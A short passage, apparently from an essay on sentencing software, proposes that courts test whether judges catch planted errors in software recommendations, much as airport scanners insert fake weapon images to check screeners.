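Courts could also test judges directly. Some airport scanners occasionally insert the image of a fake weapon to check whether the screener notices it. A court could similarly plant false advice in old files during training, since doing so in a real case would put someone's liberty at risk. It might give judges 40 files, ten with recommendations that include an invented conviction or leave out a guilty plea, and count how many of the ten mistakes they find. No court is known to have published such a test for sentencing. Green would want evidence of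 this kind before a government bought the software. If judges with a normal workload missed six of the ten mistakes, the court would need to reduce their caseload or keep the software out of sentencing.
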